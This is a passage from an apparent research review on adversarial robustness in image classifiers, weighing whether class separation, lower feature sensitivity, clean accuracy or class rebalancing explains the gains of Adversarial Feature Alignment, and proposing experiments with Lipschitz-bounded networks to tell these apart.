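| *3D-ANC* | Clustering of features | No | Published attacks on point clouds |
| Samanta and colleagues | Fisher ratio and size of clusters | No | 20-step gradient attack |
| Park and colleagues | Feature distances, clean and attacked | Lower estimate for the output | AutoAttack, plus a weaker tailored attack |
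| Singh and colleagues | Fisher ratio and silhouette score | No | AutoAttack |
| Xian and colleagues | Angles between weight vectors | No | AutoAttack |

Apart from class separation, the best-supported explanation for the robustness of Adversarial Feature Alignment on CIFAR-10 is that the network's features become less sensitive to perturbations. The loss penalises a network when a small perturbation moves an image's features towards another class. Training can reduce this loss by moving the classes apart or by making the features move less, and the measurements suggest that it did both.

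Better clean accuracy can also raise robust accuracy. An image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of correctly labelled images that stay correctly labelled under attack. In the experiment by Xian and colleagues, that share rose from 46% with base training to 56% with both penalties. If it had stayed at 46%, the higher clean accuracy would have raised robust accuracy from 25.9% to 28.8%, so by this estimate clean accuracy accounts for about a third of the gain. By the same calculation, clean accuracy accounts for nearly half of Adversarial Feature Alignment's gain over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100.

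Losses that reshape the features can improve clean accuracy without adversarial training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, give larger margins to classes whose features vary more, and penalise large distances within a class. Their method raised clean accuracy on several balanced data sets, with the largest gains on the hardest classes. Such classes leave much room for improvement, since an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labels only 16% of test images in its worst ImageNet class, compared with all of them in its best.

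Class rebalancing may also explain the gains that Xian and colleagues report. Their geometric penalty raised balanced accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points and overall accuracy by 2.7, so rare classes gained more than common ones. We would expect the same pattern from any method that gives rare classes more weight. Their listed settings also include sampling all classes equally often during training, which rebalances the data by itself. For a fair test, the base network must be trained with the same sampling.

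Gradient masking is most plausible where the attack used few gradient steps or was not tailored to the defence. The results on point clouds are the main example.

### An experiment to tell them apart

For a clean test of separation, researchers would train two networks with the same architecture, images, class sampling and main loss, and add the separation loss to only one. Every layer in both networks would have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so any increase in an image's feature margin would also increase its certified radius. Masked gradients could not affect the result, because computing the radius requires no attack.

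Comparing the radii only on images that both networks label correctly would remove the direct effect of clean accuracy. Separate results for each class would show whether the loss enlarges margins for all classes or mainly helps rare ones. The comparison is limited because these networks are already trained for large margins, so a separation loss might add little to them but still help an ordinary network.

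For ordinary networks, the experiment could start from a strong adversarial training recipe and again add only the separation loss. For each image, researchers would compute the feature margin exactly and estimate the input margin with several kinds of attack, including some that do not use gradients. Dividing the feature margin by the input margin gives the average stretching towards the boundary. Suppose an image starts with a feature margin of 1 and an input margin of 0.02:

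| After adding the loss | Feature margin | Input margin | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation explains the gain | 2 | 0.04 | 50 |
| Lower sensitivity explains the gain | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Separation brings no gain | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |

The initial stretching is 50. Rescaling the features would change the first and last columns without affecting robustness, so all the networks would need features on the same scale, for example with the same average length.

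A third network could test whether the simplex itself matters. Its last layer would have fixed weight vectors in random directions, which are already nearly as far apart as those of a simplex. If this network gained as much robustness as one with a simplex, the benefit would come from fixing the last layer or from how the features train against it, not from maximal separation.
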